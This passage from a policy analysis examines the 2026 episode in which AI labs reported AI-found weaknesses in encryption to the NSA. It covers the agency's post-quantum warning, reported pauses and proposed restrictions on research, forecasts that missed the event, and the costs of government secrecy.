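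VandeHei reported that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. The security reviews reported on 4 December suggest that the companies were poorly placed to prevent this. A pause limits how much there is to steal but does not protect the findings a company already has.

### The public warning

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (both quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

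Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare", according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat, according to a press account quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

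The mix of urgency and reassurance confused people. Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

The two official messages are consistent. A weakness that harms nobody today could still be serious, because spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. The NSA gave this as a reason for haste. If an organisation takes three years to replace its encryption and its records must stay secret for ten years after that, the old encryption has to withstand every attack developed until about 2039.

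Anthropic had also published separate papers on the new methods that same week, which added to the confusion. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to those papers. They had made Anthropic slightly less confident in the long-term security of two of the new standards, though the company saw no practical way to break them. Anthropic and OpenAI later explained that the secret findings were unrelated to the papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The advice to switch remains sound, but Anthropic's papers are a reason to build systems whose encryption can be replaced again.

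The table separates what people and agencies have confirmed from what depends on unnamed sources.

| Date, 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies warn the NSA and CAISI | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm a warning, but VandeHei names no source for the date |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One unnamed person |
| By November | OpenAI and Google pause theirs | Unnamed people |
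| 2 December | NSA and other agencies urge faster change | Official statements |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic describe the discoveries in outline | Joint statement |
| 7 December | Reuters reports proposed restrictions on research | Two unnamed people |
| 8 December | NSA denies slowing down technology | Official statement |

### What the denial leaves open

On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with AI companies as joint defence against foreign intelligence services, which it said were targeting the companies' "models, research, and people". The NSA thereby officially confirmed that foreign spies are trying to steal from AI developers, but it gave no cases and did not say whether any attempt had succeeded.

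The quoted words do not directly deny a request to pause cryptography research, since the NSA could ask for a halt in one narrow field and still believe that AI as a whole was advancing at full speed. The joint statement does not mention a pause either. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

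The request very probably happened. Several news organisations reported it, and neither company had publicly denied it when The New York Times published its account. The reports may share sources, so they cannot be treated as fully independent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the request on the record. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called encryption a special case and said he thought the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and "who sees what when".

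Altman's view is compatible with the joint statement, which endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI can accept that the decision is the government's to make and still hope the government decides differently.

According to the Reuters report, the NSA has also shown AI companies proposed rules. The companies' staff would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, it would be harder for commercial users to look for weaknesses with AI, and the NSA might get the first look at any important finding. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would become legal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export and use of strong encryption.

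### Did any forecast foresee it?

Neither Aschenbrenner's account of security nor Dean's forecast of hacking anticipated that AI would weaken encryption itself. The competition problems behind Dean's forecast usually involve exploiting a mistake in a program or its setup. The discoveries of 2026 concern the underlying mathematics, so even a perfectly written program would have the weakness if it used an affected method. The NCSC's 2025 warning of technical surprise is too general to count as a forecast of these discoveries.

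Aschenbrenner's forecast of the government's response was more accurate. He expected the government to want security clearances and tight limits on who knew a secret once AI research became important to national security, and the rules reportedly under discussion include both. But he meant secrets about how to build AI, whereas the reported restrictions cover something AI discovered. The government has not taken over OpenAI or Anthropic, which still own and protect their models.

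Dean was wrong, at least in this case, about what would prompt the government to act. In AI 2027, the government intervenes mainly because China has stolen a model, but in 2026 it intervened because the companies themselves reported a dangerous result. The forecasts therefore underrated voluntary disclosure. The companies had good reason to disclose because their own systems use the same encryption as everyone else's.

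### Why involve the agencies at all

The NSA employs some of the world's best codebreakers, and tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters compound. VandeHei wrote that no other federal agency has the technical ability and staff to attack the best models in tests and handle an encryption crisis. This may overstate the case for testing, since CAISI also evaluates models, but it is easy to believe for cryptography. A company that finds a weakness in an encryption method may not know whether the weakness is new, whether a rival state already uses it or which military systems depend on the method.

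The NSA also knows about threats that companies cannot see, because it collects foreign communications. It may learn, for example, that a spy agency is after a particular model or employee. The former White House official Brianna Rosen thought the companies needed classified assessments of this kind. A company can reasonably delay a project if it learns that foreign spies are already trying to steal the results.

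The encryption episode offers some support for this case. The companies reported what they found, and the NSA warned everyone who depends on the affected methods. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than the companies expected and that they welcomed its detailed advice. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, and Google and Mozilla also sped up theirs. Few independent researchers could have persuaded so many organisations to act within days.

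### The costs of secrecy

Mistakes in a secret review are hard to correct. If the administration did reject several models, outsiders cannot tell what standard the models failed, whether officials treated competing companies alike or whether the reasons were technical. Companies might also struggle to design a safe model without knowing the test in advance. Secrecy about an unfixed weakness is easy to justify, but the same reason does not cover the existence of the review, its general criteria or the number of models affected.

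The NSA also has conflicting interests. Its codebreakers benefit from weaknesses that foreign governments have not fixed, while its security advisers want Americans to fix their own, which are often the same ones. A right to see every important discovery first would give the codebreakers time to use it before a public warning. The warning of 2 December suggests that the NSA put defence first this time, but it came months after the first private talks, and nobody outside the government can know whether the NSA used the findings in the meantime.

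Critics doubt that the proposed rules would work. Security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, and that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that large companies and independent experts also thought controls would harm national security. Some non-American cryptographers at US companies might lose access to their own results. The companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the work for Americans.

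The value of a pause depends on how soon others would make the same discovery. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, the pause would already have used up about two-thirds of the lead. The gap in cryptography may be different, because a country can be close on general tests but further behind, or ahead, in one speciality.

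A short pause also cannot cover the time defenders need. Federal agencies have until 2030 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, so a halt until then would last at least three years. Goldwasser's argument is strong over such a period. A delay of a few weeks is easier to justify, because it would let officials work out what the first findings mean and warn the owners of the most important systems before researchers produce more findings.

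Requiring companies to report the weaknesses they discover would preserve much of the benefit of the NSA's involvement without stopping research. The agency would still learn of a weakness early, and a published deadline for telling affected users would limit how long its codebreakers could exploit it. A civilian body could then judge the models. The UK has partly separated these tasks. AISI tests models and publishes many of its results, although the NCSC helps it. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, still has the same conflict of interest as the NSA over undisclosed weaknesses, but outsiders can read how AISI tested a model and dispute its conclusions.
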